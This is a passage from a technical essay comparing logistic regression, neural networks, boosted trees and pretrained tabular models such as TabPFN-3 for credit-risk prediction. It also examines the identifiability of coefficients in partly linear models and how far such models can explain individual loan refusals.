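Credit data give a broader comparison. Baesens, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction*, tested 33 methods on 14 data sets about loan defaults. They used five-fold cross-validation and tried 20 settings for each method that needed tuning. These are some of the averages:

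| | AUC | Log loss |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.715 | 0.446 |
| MLP | 0.740 | 0.470 |
| RealMLP | 0.742 | 0.515 |
| TabM | 0.742 | 0.417 |
| CatBoost | 0.750 | 0.414 |

The MLP ranks borrowers better than logistic regression does, but its probabilities are worse. TabM, which is also a neural network, does better than logistic regression on both measures.

The lender could also recalibrate the MLP, adjusting its probabilities after training. In *Beyond IID*, recalibration improved the log loss of most models, but not RealMLP, on problems with more than two classes.

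These averages come mostly from large data sets. Only five of the 14 have fewer than 10,000 loans, and the largest has 532,428. The averages show that a tuned network usually ranks borrowers better than a linear score, but not how many loans the network needs to do so.

### How a pretrained tabular model works

Hollmann and colleagues introduced the first widely known pretrained tabular model, TabPFN, in 2023 and published a second version in *Nature* in 2025. *TabPFN-3* (2026), a technical report from Prior Labs, the company that now develops the model, describes the latest version.

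1. A program invents a table. It draws a random network of causes and effects, picks a formula for each effect, adds random noise and computes all the values. It then picks one variable as the outcome and others as the inputs.
2. The program hides the outcomes of some rows. The model receives everything else and predicts the hidden outcomes, and training adjusts its parameters to make the predictions better.
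3. The program repeats this with a huge number of different tables. The original TabPFN trained on millions. The parameters then stay fixed.
4. The lender enters the 2,400 past loans with their outcomes, together with the new applicants. The model summarizes each column, condenses each row into a list of numbers, and compares every applicant with the past loans.
5. The predicted probability is a weighted average of the past outcomes.

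For one applicant x, the last step is

P(default) = Σᵢ aᵢ(x) · yᵢ

where yᵢ is 1 if past loan i defaulted and 0 if the borrower repaid. The weights aᵢ(x) are positive and add up to 1. If the weights on past defaulters add up to 0.12, the applicant's predicted risk is 12%. The model calculates the weights from the whole table, so two borrowers who match only on an irrelevant attribute need not influence each other's predictions. By default, TabPFN-3 repeats the process eight times with different column orders and scalings, and averages the results.

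None of the model's 53 million parameters change in response to the lender's data. Researchers call this approach in-context learning because the labeled loans are part of the input.

Baesens and colleagues explain that this training teaches the model to approximate Bayesian prediction. An ideal Bayesian predictor would average the predictions of every mechanism that could have produced the lender's table, weighting each mechanism by how common it was in the training tables and how well it explains the loans.

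Suppose that 90% of similar training tables came from additive mechanisms and 10% from mechanisms with an interaction. For one applicant, the additive mechanisms imply a risk of 10% and the interaction mechanisms imply 30%. If the lender's loan data are twice as likely under an interaction, the weight on interactions rises from 10% to 18%, and the predicted risk is 13.6%. With more loans, the data might be 20 times as likely under an interaction, which would raise the weight to 69% and the predicted risk to 23.8%. The prediction starts close to the additive answer of 10% and moves away from it as evidence for an interaction accumulates. Wilson recommends this kind of soft preference for simplicity.

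### Why prior training changes the argument

In the earlier example with 55 extra coefficients and 200 records, the best mix had a lower excess error (0.098) than the linear model (0.125). But the analyst had to know that the nonlinear remainder had a variance of 0.1 to calculate the ideal mixing weight.

Prior training can supply that knowledge. Suppose a model has trained on many tables in which the 55 coefficients were random draws from a normal distribution and the remainder had an average variance of 0.1. Bayes' rule then multiplies each estimated coefficient by

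0.1 / (0.1 + 55/n)

This equals the best λ from the earlier calculation, so the pretrained model would shrink the nonlinear part by the right amount at every sample size without validation data.

The model can also learn which patterns are likely. If a single term accounted for the whole remainder in nearly every training table, the model would favour fits with one large coefficient. With 200 records, that coefficient would typically be about 4.5 standard errors from zero, so the model could usually identify it and ignore the other 54, which would reduce the excess error to about 0.04.

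Premise 2 therefore applies differently to a pretrained model. The lender still has only 3,000 loans, but no longer has to estimate the network's parameters from them. The loans are needed only to identify which of the patterns learned in advance fits best. This removes much of the variance that hurts an ordinary network on a small table.

Limited training also matters less, because the developer has already done most of the computing. The developer trained TabPFN-3 on more than 8 trillion tokens, or units of data, while the lender needs only one pass through the model and no tuning. But TabPFN-3's free license does not cover commercial use, so a lender would have to buy a license or choose another model.

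Prior training can also make predictions worse. If the remainder in the training tables had a variance of 1.0 instead of 0.1, the same rule would keep 78% of each extra coefficient at n = 200, and the excess error would be 0.199, much higher than the linear model's. Baesens and colleagues warn that lending data may differ from synthetic tables, for example because a lender observes repayment only for the applicants it accepted.

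### Pretrained models on small tables

When Erickson and colleagues launched TabArena in June 2025, the second version of TabPFN led by a wide margin on the 33 tables within its limits of 10,000 training rows and 500 inputs. By May 2026, Prior Labs had reported that one pass of TabPFN-3, without tuning, won at least 80% of its comparisons with tuned and averaged versions of CatBoost, LightGBM and XGBoost across all 51 tables.

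Several groups have built competitors to TabPFN. *TabICLv2* (2026) reports performance similar to a version of TabPFN-2.5 on tables with fewer than 10,000 rows, and better performance on larger ones. *Tabular foundation models for non-tabular tasks* (2026) cites another, TabFM, which Google Research released that year.

*Beyond IID* compares 11 models, including a linear one, on 142 tables, some of which are smaller data sets. Pretrained models did best both on tables with 100 to 1,000 training rows and on those with 1,000 to 10,000. Across tables of all sizes, they clearly beat every other type of model on half and matched the best on another fifth. Each tuned model was tried with only 25 random settings, so a longer search might have narrowed the gap. Some of the researchers work for Prior Labs or helped to develop the pretrained models.

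Baesens and colleagues, who work at universities and a bank, reached similar conclusions about credit. TabPFN-3 had an average AUC of 0.764 and a log loss of 0.389, the best of any method on both measures. It ranked borrowers better than logistic regression did on all 14 data sets, including the German table of 1,000 credit applicants on which logistic regression narrowly beat the MLP in Elhadri and colleagues' study.

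To measure the effect of sample size, Baesens and colleagues took nine data sets with at least 30,000 loans and cut them down in small steps, using default settings for every model. With 750 loans, including test data, the average AUCs were 0.700 for TabPFN-3, 0.693 for TabICLv2, 0.677 for CatBoost and 0.673 for logistic regression. With 30,000 loans, TabPFN-3's lead over CatBoost had shrunk from 0.023 to 0.009. The most complex model therefore had its largest advantage on the smaller samples, the opposite of what a simple reading of premise 3 would suggest. Results at the smallest sizes were too noisy to rank the models.

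The advantage was larger for predicting how much of a loan the lender loses after a default. With 130 records, TabPFN-3 explained an average of 45% of the variance in losses across four data sets, compared with 17% for linear regression.

Not every pretrained model does this well. On the 14 default data sets, the original TabPFN had an average AUC of 0.703, below logistic regression's 0.715, and Mitra, another early model, reached only 0.723. A likely reason for TabPFN's low score is its limit of 1,000 training rows and 100 numerical inputs, which *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes.

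Boosted trees also remain competitive on medical data. In *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026), TabPFN-3 scored 0.842 on a diabetes data set and XGBoost scored 0.828, but the difference was smaller than the variation between runs. XGBoost was clearly ahead on two intensive-care databases, scoring 0.819 against 0.792 on MIMIC and 0.792 against 0.759 on eICU.

### Where a linear model still does better

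Genetics provides one of the strongest cases for simple models. In *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines* (*Nature Methods*, 2025), Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders tested how well seven deep learning models predict changes in a cell's gene activity when researchers alter one or two of its genes. Five of the models were pretrained on large collections of cells.

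For pairs of genes, the simplest useful baseline added together the changes that each gene caused alone. The deep models trained on 100 single genes and 62 pairs. The additive baseline used no pairs, yet it predicted the remaining 62 pairs more accurately than any of the deep models. For single genes missing from the training data, none of the deep models consistently beat a linear model or even the average of the training examples.

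In *Deep Learning-Based Genetic Perturbation Models Do Outperform Uninformative Baselines on Well-Calibrated Metrics*, Miller and colleagues (2025) dispute the wider conclusion. They argue that common error measures barely distinguish a good prediction from an uninformative one, such as the average, and that deep models outperform uninformative predictions on measures that do distinguish them. This is a serious objection to the comparison with averages, but a weaker one to the result for pairs, because the sum of two measured effects is already an informative prediction.

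The genetic models were also pretrained, so pretraining alone does not guarantee that a model beats a linear one. TabPFN is pretrained on the task it will later perform, predicting hidden outcomes from labeled rows. The genetic models mostly learned general patterns of gene activity, then had to learn the effects of alterations from a few hundred examples or fewer.

In lending, logistic regression predicts the overall default rate best. Across the 14 data sets, its average prediction was 0.08 percentage points too low. TabPFN-3's was 1.42 points too low, and it underestimated the rate on every data set. With that average error, a lender using TabPFN-3 on 1,000 loans with a true default rate of 10% would expect about 86 defaults instead of 100, and might set aside too little money.

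Logistic regression has an advantage here because, when its constant term isn't penalised, fitting makes the average predicted risk equal to the default rate in the training data. The lender could correct most of TabPFN-3's error by adding a constant to its scores, so the error is more a reason to check a pretrained model's probabilities than to reject the model.

Logistic regression also compares better with boosted trees when defaults are rare. Baesens and colleagues removed defaults from six large data sets until only 0.25% of the loans were defaults. The AUC of CatBoost, a boosted-tree model, fell from 0.770 to 0.683, while logistic regression's fell from 0.716 to 0.689. TabPFN-3 still had the highest AUC, at 0.718. The smallest of these data sets had more than 23,000 loans but only about 59 defaults, so a data set with many rows can still have few examples of the outcome being predicted.

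### Which problems favor the simple model

Some of the reasons for expecting a linear model to win have support from measurements, while others rest on theory alone.

| Feature of the problem | Theoretical reason | Measured evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Few rows per input | Each extra coefficient adds more estimation error | Mixed for ordinary networks; against the linear model when the rival is a good pretrained model |
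| High noise | A flexible model needs more rows to catch up | None that isolates noise |
| Nearly additive outcome | Flexibility has little to gain | Supportive in the gene-pair experiment and consistent with the near tie on German credit |
| Few cases of the rarer outcome | The pattern rests on few informative rows | Supportive against boosted trees, but not against pretrained models |
| Changed conditions after training | A network may have learned interactions that no longer hold | None in favor of linear models |

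Having few rows per input used to be the most obvious reason to choose a simple model. Prior Labs tested TabPFN-3 on six data sets, mostly from biology and medicine, with 1,117 to 22,215 inputs but only 102 to 322 rows, too few for an ordinary network to estimate a separate effect for each input. TabPFN-3 had the best average AUC when it combined 32 passes over different subsets of the inputs. The comparison was mainly with tree-based methods, which easily fit chance patterns in such data, so a well-penalized linear model might be harder to beat.

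The argument that high noise favours simpler models rests on the earlier formula, in which doubling the noise variance doubles the number of examples a flexible model needs. Loan defaults are noisy, and the differences in AUC between methods are modest. But the benchmarks compare different data sets, which vary in many ways besides noise. A direct test would be to add known amounts of noise to the same outcomes and check when the ranking of the models changes.

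Changed conditions are harder to assess because the term covers several situations. *Beyond IID* includes tests on later periods and on new groups, such as a hospital that contributed no training data. Pretrained models did relatively badly on new groups, even after the researchers adjusted for table size and other features, but had no clear disadvantage on later periods. The models that beat them on new groups were tuned trees and networks, so this is not evidence for linear models. A linear score would also become wrong if a recession changed how debt affects default.

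The choice of held-out data also matters in these tests. For two data sets whose rows fall into groups, splitting the rows at random instead of by group substantially changed the ranking of the models. Guo and colleagues' comparisons between universities have a similar weakness.

A lender with 3,000 loans can therefore no longer assume that a small data set favours a simple model. Logistic regression is still worth fitting, because it takes seconds and sometimes matches a tuned network. But a partly linear model that beats both logistic regression and an ordinary MLP may predict worse than a pretrained model, and none of these benchmarks directly compares partly linear models with pretrained ones.

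The lender could also combine logistic regression with a pretrained model, using validation loans to choose how to weight their scores. The result would be a partly linear model whose nonlinear part needs no training on the lender's own loans. Erickson and colleagues found that a weighted average of all the models in TabArena predicted better than any single one, which supports the general idea behind premise 4.

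## What the linear coefficients mean when a network shares their inputs

According to premise 5, the linear part of a partly linear model stays readable. A loan officer can read each attribute's coefficient, but it describes how the whole model treats that attribute only if the network adds no linear effect of its own. Ordinary training does not ensure this when both parts receive the same inputs.

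### One set of predictions, many sets of coefficients

Suppose that a model's score for one attribute is bx + N(x), where b is the linear coefficient and N(x) is the network's output. Mixing weights would change the sizes of the numbers but not the argument. For any number c,

bx + N(x) = (b − c)x + [N(x) + cx]

The two sides are equal for every x. A network can produce the extra cx with a few rectifier units, so training could return either version.

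Suppose the network ignores debt and the lender's coefficient for debt is 0.7, so each extra unit of debt roughly doubles the odds of default. Moving c = 0.7 from the coefficient into the network makes the coefficient zero, and debt seems not to matter. Moving c = 1.4 makes it −0.7, and debt seems to halve the odds. All three versions give every applicant the same probability of default, so the lender would refuse the same people but might give them opposite reasons. Because the predictions are identical, held-out data cannot reveal the problem and training on more loans would not remove it.

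Statisticians say that such coefficients are not identifiable. Rügamer (2023), in *A New PHO-rmula for Improved Performance of Semi-Structured Networks*, defines the term for mixed models. The linear part is identifiable if you cannot subtract a list of numbers, one for each training case and not all zero, from the linear scores and add the same list to the network's scores without changing the loss. The definition assumes that both parts can produce the shifted scores. It covers only the linear part because the network part is almost never unique.

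Rügamer, Kolb and colleagues (2021), in *deepregression*, demonstrate the problem with a very simple case. They generated 1,000 cases from y = 2x plus noise, then trained a model with a linear term in x and a network that also received x. The linear coefficient was 0.907, while ordinary regression on the same data gave 2.010. To fit the data, the network must have supplied most of the missing slope of 1.1, although the linear term alone could have captured the pattern. Interpreting the coefficient as the effect of x would underestimate that effect by more than half.

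How much of the linear pattern the network absorbs varies widely. In *A Functional Extension of Semi-Structured Networks*, Rügamer, Liew and colleagues (2024) predicted the turning forces on people's joints from motion sensors. Their network absorbed almost all of the linear pattern, so the linear part of the model showed no effect for a sensor on the shank until they applied a correction. In a model of US flight delays, by contrast, Rügamer found that the same correction barely changed most of the curves, though it enlarged the effects of scheduled departure and arrival times. An analyst cannot tell from the uncorrected coefficients alone how much of the pattern the network has absorbed.

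### Taking the linear pattern out of the network

Every remedy adds a rule for dividing the linear pattern between the linear part and the network. A weight penalty on the network already acts as such a rule, because it favors fitting the pattern with the unpenalized linear part. The resulting coefficients still depend on the strength of the penalty and the design of the network.

Rügamer, Kolb and Klein (2021), in *Semi-Structured Deep Distributional Regression*, use a stricter rule called orthogonalization and apply it throughout training. Just before its last layer, a network computes a set of features, and its output is a weighted sum of them. The method regresses each feature on the linear inputs by least squares and keeps only the residuals. If X is the table of linear inputs, with one row per case, and U is the table of features, the method replaces U with

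(I − X(XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀ) U

The network's output then contains nothing that a weighted sum of the linear inputs could reproduce on those cases, so the linear part has to account for the whole linear pattern. They prove that this makes the linear part identifiable. In the example with y = 2x, the estimated coefficient is 2.002.

Rügamer describes the practical problems with orthogonalizing during training. Training usually processes cases in small batches, so the regression uses only the current batch. If the batch contains fewer cases than there are linear inputs, the regression fits perfectly, leaving residuals of zero, and the network contributes nothing. The lender's cubic curves provide 15 inputs, so with batches of 10 loans the network would learn nothing. Even with batches of 32, the regression would remove nearly half the variance of a feature unrelated to the inputs.

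Predictions also depend on the batch, so an applicant could get different default risks on Monday and Tuesday because different people applied on those days. This extra error shrinks in proportion as the batch grows, and the lender can avoid it by switching off the regression after training if the network has learned features without a linear pattern. The constrained model also trains more slowly, which is harder to avoid. In simulations, the number of extra training steps grew in proportion to the number of linear inputs, and with 10 such inputs the constrained model needed several times as many steps as an unconstrained one.

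When there are more cases than linear inputs, the constrained model can make exactly the same predictions as the unconstrained one, so any loss of accuracy, which can be large, is not due to approximation error. On an airfoil data set, the mean squared error was 119 for an additive model, 22 for a network alone and 113 for a combination of the two that was orthogonalized during training. The network part of the combination had shrunk almost to nothing.

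Rügamer therefore proposes orthogonalizing after training instead:

1. Train the mix without any constraint.
2. Calculate the network's output for every training case.
3. Regress that output on the linear inputs by least squares.
4. Add the resulting coefficients to the linear part, and subtract the fitted values from the network's output.

If b̂ is the list of trained coefficients and N̂ the list of network outputs, both already multiplied by their mixing weights, the corrected coefficients are

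b̃ = b̂ + (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀ N̂

The correction adds a quantity to one part of the model and subtracts it from the other, so every prediction stays the same. It takes about as long as computing predictions for the training data once. It needs only running totals, so it is exact even when the data is processed in batches. If training penalized wiggly curves, the regression in step 3 needs the same penalty, or the regression will move too much into the curves.

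On the airfoil data, a mix that trained freely and received this correction afterward had an error of 6, compared with the network's 22. On the other five data sets, the two had roughly equal errors. Rügamer reports the best of several settings for each method, so the errors are probably a little low.

Wang and colleagues use another rule, sequential training, which fits the choice model first and freezes it before training the network. This gives the coefficients of an ordinary choice model, which are usually unique. However, they describe only the choice model, and the network can still add to the response to a fare or cancel part of it.

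With squared error, ordinary regression leaves no linear pattern in its residuals, so the network has little linear effect to add. This is not true of models that end in a sigmoid or softmax. In logistic regression, leaving out a strong nonlinear effect of one attribute shrinks the coefficients of the others toward zero, even if the attributes are unrelated. The network then has to supply the rest of each slope, so the frozen coefficients understate the effects in the final model.

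In *Beyond Black-Box Predictions*, Thielmann, Reuter and Säfken (2025) train a separate curve for each attribute alongside a transformer that handles interactions. During training they randomly switch off some of the curves or the interaction part, so a single curve sometimes has to predict the outcome alone. This pulls each curve toward the average outcome at each value of its attribute, which includes the effects of anything correlated with that attribute. Suppose two attributes with variance 1 have a correlation of 0.8, and each adds 1 to the outcome per unit. Regression on both gives each a coefficient of 1, but the average outcome rises by 1.8 per unit of either. A loan officer reading a curve would need to know which of these numbers it shows.

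### What the corrected coefficient measures

Orthogonalization makes the coefficient unique for a given model and sample. Suppose that the linear slope is 0.5 and the network outputs 1.5x + 0.1x³, so the total score is 2x + 0.1x³. If x is symmetric around zero, regressing the network's output on x gives a slope of

1.5 + 0.1 · E[x⁴] / E[x²]

For a standard normal x, the ratio is 3, so the corrected coefficient is 0.5 + 1.5 + 0.3 = 2.3. If x is spread evenly between −1 and 1, the ratio is 0.6 and the corrected coefficient is 2.06.

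| | Linear part | Network part |
|---|---|---|
| Before correction | 0.5x | 1.5x + 0.1x³ |
| Corrected, x standard normal | 2.3x | −0.3x + 0.1x³ |
| Corrected, x even from −1 to 1 | 2.06x | −0.06x + 0.1x³ |

The total score is the same in every row. Its local slope, or how fast the score rises near a particular x, is 2 + 0.3x², which equals 2 at x = 0, 2.3 at x = 1 and 3.2 at x = 2. The corrected coefficient is a weighted average of these local slopes, with weights that depend on where the training cases lie, so a lender that used this model in two cities could calculate a different coefficient for each.

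Richer curves reduce this dependence. If the linear part also contained x² and x³, the correction would move the whole expression 2x + 0.1x³ into the readable curve for either distribution. But curves of single attributes cannot represent interactions. Suppose the score also contains 0.5xz, where x is debt, z is the size of the loan and the two are unrelated. The correction then adds 0.5 times the average loan size to the coefficient for debt. The coefficient is therefore larger in a sample with a larger average loan size, even though the model has not changed.

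The corrected coefficients are the same as those from a least-squares regression of the model's total score on the linear inputs. An analyst could therefore calculate them for any network, including one trained without a linear part, although a linear part may still improve the predictions.

The coefficient describes how the score varies with an attribute, not the attribute's causal effect. An attribute may be useful for prediction only because it is correlated with something else that matters. For example, people with old bank accounts may default less because they have had steady incomes for years. In that case, keeping an account open for longer would not in itself make a borrower safer.

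### Giving the two parts different inputs

Economists had a partly linear model long before these mixes, and it avoids the ambiguity by giving the two parts different inputs. Peter Robinson analyzed it in the journal *Econometrica* in 1988:

y = θd + g(z) + ε

Here d is the attribute of interest, z is all the other attributes, g is an unknown function and ε is noise that averages zero for any values of d and z. Because d is not an input to g, g cannot reproduce the term θd unless z determines d exactly.

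Suppose the lender wants to know whether higher interest rates make people pay late. Simply comparing borrowers would mislead, since the lender charges risky borrowers more and they would often pay late anyway. Robinson's approach first removes whatever the other attributes can predict, both from the interest rate d and from the number of days late y:

θ̂ = Σᵢ (dᵢ − m̂(zᵢ)) (yᵢ − ℓ̂(zᵢ)) / Σᵢ (dᵢ − m̂(zᵢ))²

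The function m̂ predicts the rate from z, and ℓ̂ predicts the days late from z. The formula regresses the residuals for days late on the residuals for the rate. For example, the functions might predict a rate of 10% and a payment 20 days late for a borrower whose actual figures are 12% and 26 days. The residuals are then 2 percentage points and 6 days. If other borrowers' residuals have the same ratio, θ̂ is 3 days per percentage point.

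Robinson made the two predictions with kernel regression, which averages the outcomes of similar cases. Double machine learning, which Victor Chernozhukov and colleagues set out in 2018, allows neural networks and other flexible methods instead. It also uses cross-fitting, in which the analyst divides the data into several parts and predicts the cases in each part with models trained on the other parts, so that overfitting does not distort the residuals.

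The method tolerates imperfect predictions because their errors affect θ̂ mainly when multiplied together. If both predictions are typically wrong by 0.1, and the part of d that z cannot predict has variance 1, the bias is around 0.01. If the analyst instead estimated g alone, subtracted it from y and regressed the result on d, an error of 0.1 could produce a bias of about 0.1.

Even so, the usual theory requires the typical error of both predictions to shrink faster than n^(−1/4). If the analyst knows only that a function of five inputs has a limited slope, the guaranteed rate is n^(−1/7), which is too slow. The usual confidence intervals therefore require the functions to be smoother or simpler than a limited slope implies.

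Zhong and Wang (2021), in *Neural Networks for Partially Linear Quantile Regression*, also give the linear part and the network separate inputs, and train them together. Their model predicts a chosen quantile of the outcome, such as the median or the 90th percentile. They prove that the errors in the linear coefficients shrink in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the sample size, and become approximately normal. This allows confidence intervals for the coefficients even though the network converges more slowly. The proof covers the best fit within a class of sparse networks, so it doesn't apply to a network whose training stopped too early to reach that fit.

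These methods also need interest rates to vary in ways the other attributes don't explain. If the lender sets every rate by a fixed formula from those attributes, d − m̂(z) is close to zero for everyone, leaving too little variation to estimate θ̂. If higher rates affect some borrowers more than others, θ̂ is an average that gives extra weight to those whose rates are hard to predict. A causal interpretation also requires that no unrecorded factor affects both the rate and late payment. If loan officers charge more when an applicant seems evasive, without recording it, θ̂ will mix the effect of the rate with that of whatever made the applicant evasive. The lender cannot test for this with the loan records alone.

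Separate inputs can also make predictions worse. In Robinson's model, a higher rate adds the same number of days for everybody. Guo and colleagues included a network to capture interactions that such a model cannot represent.

### Value curves and the age of 71.58

Guo and colleagues give the same powers of every attribute to both parts of their model and do not orthogonalize, so their value curves are not identifiable. They still draw specific conclusions from the curves. In the depression data, the curve for age is negative for younger people and positive for older ones. They report a threshold of 71.58 years and conclude that the risk of depression starts to increase after that age. Logistic regression gave a threshold of 95.83, which they consider unrealistic.

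The threshold appears to be the age where the curve changes sign, but the curve starts to rise earlier, at its lowest point. For example, if the curve were a parabola equal to zero at 18, the youngest age in the data, and at 71.58, its lowest point would be at about 45, and its contribution to risk would increase from there.

The zero line is also partly arbitrary. Guo and colleagues' polynomials have no constant term, so each curve equals zero at whatever age the analyst codes as zero. Measuring age as years above 50 would force the curve through zero at 50, and the network could offset the shift by adding a constant.

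Finally, the linear effect of age can move between the two parts without changing any patient's predicted risk. If the age scale s runs from 0 at age 18 to 1 at age 104, the illustrative parabola is s² − 0.623s. Moving 0.1s from this curve to the network leaves s² − 0.723s, which crosses zero at age 80.2 instead of 71.6.

The importance weights are also ambiguous. Each one multiplies a curve, so doubling the weight and halving the curve's coefficients leaves their product unchanged. Guo and colleagues report weights of 0.221 for body mass index, 0.218 for medical spending and 0.155 for age, and advise doctors to prioritize patients' body weight and finances. They also conclude from the corresponding weights for universities that frequent visits by employers are the most effective way to improve a university's reputation. Both recommendations treat a weight as a causal effect, which the data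 could not support even if the weights were unique.

Guo and colleagues generated data from three known curves plus pairwise interactions. The curves fitted by the mix rose and fell where the true ones did, whereas the slopes from linear regression had the wrong sign for two of the three attributes. This suggests that ordinary training can leave recognizable curves in the linear part.

But a regression slope with the "wrong" sign may correctly describe an attribute's average effect. Suppose the interactions are pairwise products of three attributes, each of which averages 0.5. Each attribute then gains an average slope of 0.5 from each of the other two. An attribute whose own curve has a slope of −0.5 would raise the score by 0.5 per unit on average, so a positive regression slope would be correct.

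To find the age at which predicted risk starts to rise, the clinic could use the whole model to predict every patient's risk with their age set to 50 and their other attributes unchanged, then average the predictions. It would repeat this for other ages and look for the lowest average. It should leave out impossible combinations, such as a 40-year-old who has been married for 50 years. Retraining the model on different random samples of the patients would show how precisely the data determine this age. The result would describe which ages the model associates with higher risk, not how growing older affects a given person.

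### Responses to price and time

Wang and colleagues take much of their interpretation from the whole model, which avoids the problem of shared inputs. In the travel survey, they calculate elasticities, the percentage change in the probability of choosing an option when a cost or travel time rises by 1%. Moving a linear effect between the two parts leaves the probabilities unchanged, so it leaves the elasticities unchanged too. These are some of their results for a mix with δ = 0.008:

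| | Choice model | Mix | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bus use, when the bus fare rises | −0.577 | −0.936 | −1.842 |
| Walking, when walking time rises | −1.778 | −2.476 | −6.298 |
| Autonomous vehicle use, when its cost rises | −0.408 | −1.670 | −5.919 |
| Walking, when the bus fare rises | 0.149 | −0.262 | −0.563 |

In the first three rows, the mix's values fall between those of the other two models, and Wang and colleagues describe the mix as a reasonable compromise. In the last row, however, both the mix and the network predict that a more expensive bus makes people less likely to walk, which is implausible. Of the 36 elasticities for how the cost or time of one option affects another, nine are negative in the network and seven in the mix. The mix makes most of the implausible responses smaller but removes few of them.

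The choice model's formula is the reason it has no negative values among these 36. When one option becomes less attractive, the formula raises the probabilities of all the others by the same percentage, so the regular pattern is not evidence that travelers behave this way. Wang and colleagues report the elasticities without margins of error, so it is unclear which of the smaller ones would keep their sign after retraining.

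Their plots of utility are harder to interpret because the softmax depends only on differences between utilities, and the network calculates every utility from all the inputs. Adding the same function of the bus fare to all five utilities would change them without changing any probability. In one plot, the network's utility for the bus at first increases with the fare, which they say violates basic economics. But the bus could still become less likely as the fare rises, if the other utilities increase faster. Plotting the probability of taking the bus would show whether the model really predicts that a higher fare makes people more likely to take it.

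### The mixing weight as a measurement

Guo and colleagues use the fitted weight to measure how complex a problem is, and Wang and colleagues use the best weight to measure how complete a theory is. Both interpretations are doubtful because either part of a jointly trained mix can grow or shrink to offset a change in the weight, and their own results give further reasons for doubt.

For the university rankings, Guo and colleagues report a fitted λ of 0.10 with straight lines, 0.50 with quadratic curves and 0.56 with cubic ones, using the same universities and comparisons each time. λ rose as the curves became more flexible, but it should have fallen if it measured the complexity that the readable part cannot capture. With straight lines, λ was barely above 0.1, the cutoff at which they recommend a simple additive model, even though a network with the same inputs predicted clearly better than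 the mix.

Wang and colleagues find that the best δ is 0.008 for travel, 0.05 for delayed payments and 0.9 for gambles. They conclude that the linear choice model and the discounting formula are relatively complete, while prospect theory has more room for improvement. They acknowledge that the best δ depends on the performance measure and suggest treating it as a range. For travel with a three-layer network, accuracy is highest at 0.008, but log loss is lowest at 10⁻⁵ among the values of δ they tabulate. With five layers, accuracy is highest at 0.05, while log loss is lowest for the choice model alone.

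Held-out log loss gives a more direct measure of completeness. The analyst compares how much the theory improves on ignoring all the attributes with how much the best available model does. For delayed payments, ignoring the attributes gives a log loss of 0.693, the theory gives 0.684 and the best mix 0.437. The theory therefore achieves 0.009 of a possible improvement of 0.256, or about 4%. Wang and colleagues' results from sequential training give:

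| | No attributes | Theory | Best model | Share achieved by theory | Best δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel | 1.41 | 1.254 | 1.207 | 77% | 0.008 |
| Delayed payments | 0.693 | 0.684 | 0.437 | 4% | 0.05 |
| Gambles | 0.690 | 0.602 | 0.318 | 24% | 0.9 |

By this measure, the discounting formula is the least complete of the three theories, although its small δ suggests that it is nearly as complete as the travel model. The shares are rough because they use the lowest log loss on the test data. The flexible models may also have learned patterns specific to people who appeared in both the training and test sets, which would make the theories seem less complete than they are for new people.

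An analyst can use orthogonalization instead of λ to measure how nearly additive a model is. If the linear inputs include a constant, the corrected parts are uncorrelated, so their variances add up to the variance of the total score. Rügamer proposes importance measures based on this property. In the cubic example with a standard normal x, the linear part has a variance of 5.29 and the network part 0.06, so the linear part accounts for 99% of the variation in the score. This share depends only on the total score and the sample, so rescaling λ does not affect it. A low share could reflect real interactions or a network that has fitted noise, so the analyst should also check whether the network part improves predictions on held-out cases.

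## How much a decision maker can see in a partly linear model

Once an analyst has corrected the coefficients, the linear part of a partly linear model contains all of the linear pattern in the model's scores. The rest of each score still comes from a network that a loan officer cannot follow. This matters less when the officer is checking the general rule for debt than when the officer has to justify one refusal. It also depends on whether another model would let the officer see more without predicting worse.

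### What "interpretable" can mean

A model is interpretable in the strictest sense if a person can work out its predictions by hand. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) call this simulatability in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* and list decision trees as an example. They list linear regression and additive models under decomposability, which requires only that each component make sense on its own. The lender's card meets both standards, but a partly linear model doesn't fully meet either, because nobody can do the network's arithmetic by hand or say what its hidden units stand for.

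The value functions of Guo and colleagues provide decomposability for only one part of the model, and that part can be small. In the bank model, 37 of the 48 customer attributes affect the prediction only through the network. In one version of the depression model, the same is true of sex and smoking status, so a physician cannot see how the model uses either. If a lender's model hid an attribute in this way, a regulator might ask about that attribute first.

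An analyst can also explain a single prediction after the model has made it. LIME, a widely used method, fits a small linear model to the original model's predictions for cases close to the one being explained. SHAP assigns each attribute a share of the difference between the prediction and the average prediction. Both work on any model, including the network part of a partly linear model. But Schwartz, Berton and van Erven (2026) object in *Partially Interpretable Decision Trees* that users typically don't know how accurate such an approximation is, or how far from the case it still holds.

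People also call a model interpretable when its behavior seems plausible. Guo and colleagues defend their age threshold for depression by arguing that most people below it could be enjoying their retirement, and they describe a rival model's curves for education and marriage as counterintuitive, if not wrong. A physician's opinion of a curve is useful, but it doesn't show whether the model's predictions follow the curve. An absurd curve may accurately show that the model has learned something absurd, in which case the physician needs to see it.

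### A refusal that the curves do not explain

Suppose the lender refuses anyone whose predicted risk of default is above 10%, which means a score above −2.2. One applicant's score breaks down as follows, after correction and with the mixing weights already applied:

| | Contribution to score |
|---|---|
| Constant | −2.0 |
| Income | −0.6 |
| Existing debt | +0.3 |
| Years in current job | −0.4 |
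| Age of oldest account | −0.3 |
| Size of loan | +0.2 |
| Linear part, total | −2.8 |
| Network | +1.3 |
| Final score | −1.5 |

The linear part alone gives a risk of 5.7%, well within the limit, but the network raises it to 18.2% and the lender refuses the loan. An officer looking for reasons in the curves will find only debt and loan size. Without those two contributions, the score would be −2.0 and the risk 11.9%, which is still too high, so a letter giving them as the reasons would mislead the applicant. The refusal depends on the network, perhaps on some combination of income, debt and loan size, but the officer cannot tell which combination.

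The officer can at least see how much the network contributed. *Partially Interpretable Estimators (PIE)* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2021) describes a model that adds boosted trees to additive curves and, for every prediction, lists the trees' contribution beside those of the attributes. In the paper's example, a patient with Parkinson's disease, the trees contributed only 0.011 and the curves accounted for about 92% of the prediction.

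A lender could keep the same record for each decision. It should measure the network's contribution relative to its average over past applicants, because a constant can be shifted between the linear part and the network without changing the prediction. It should also record what the decision would have been without the network. If the two decisions differ, a person can review the case before the lender sends a refusal.

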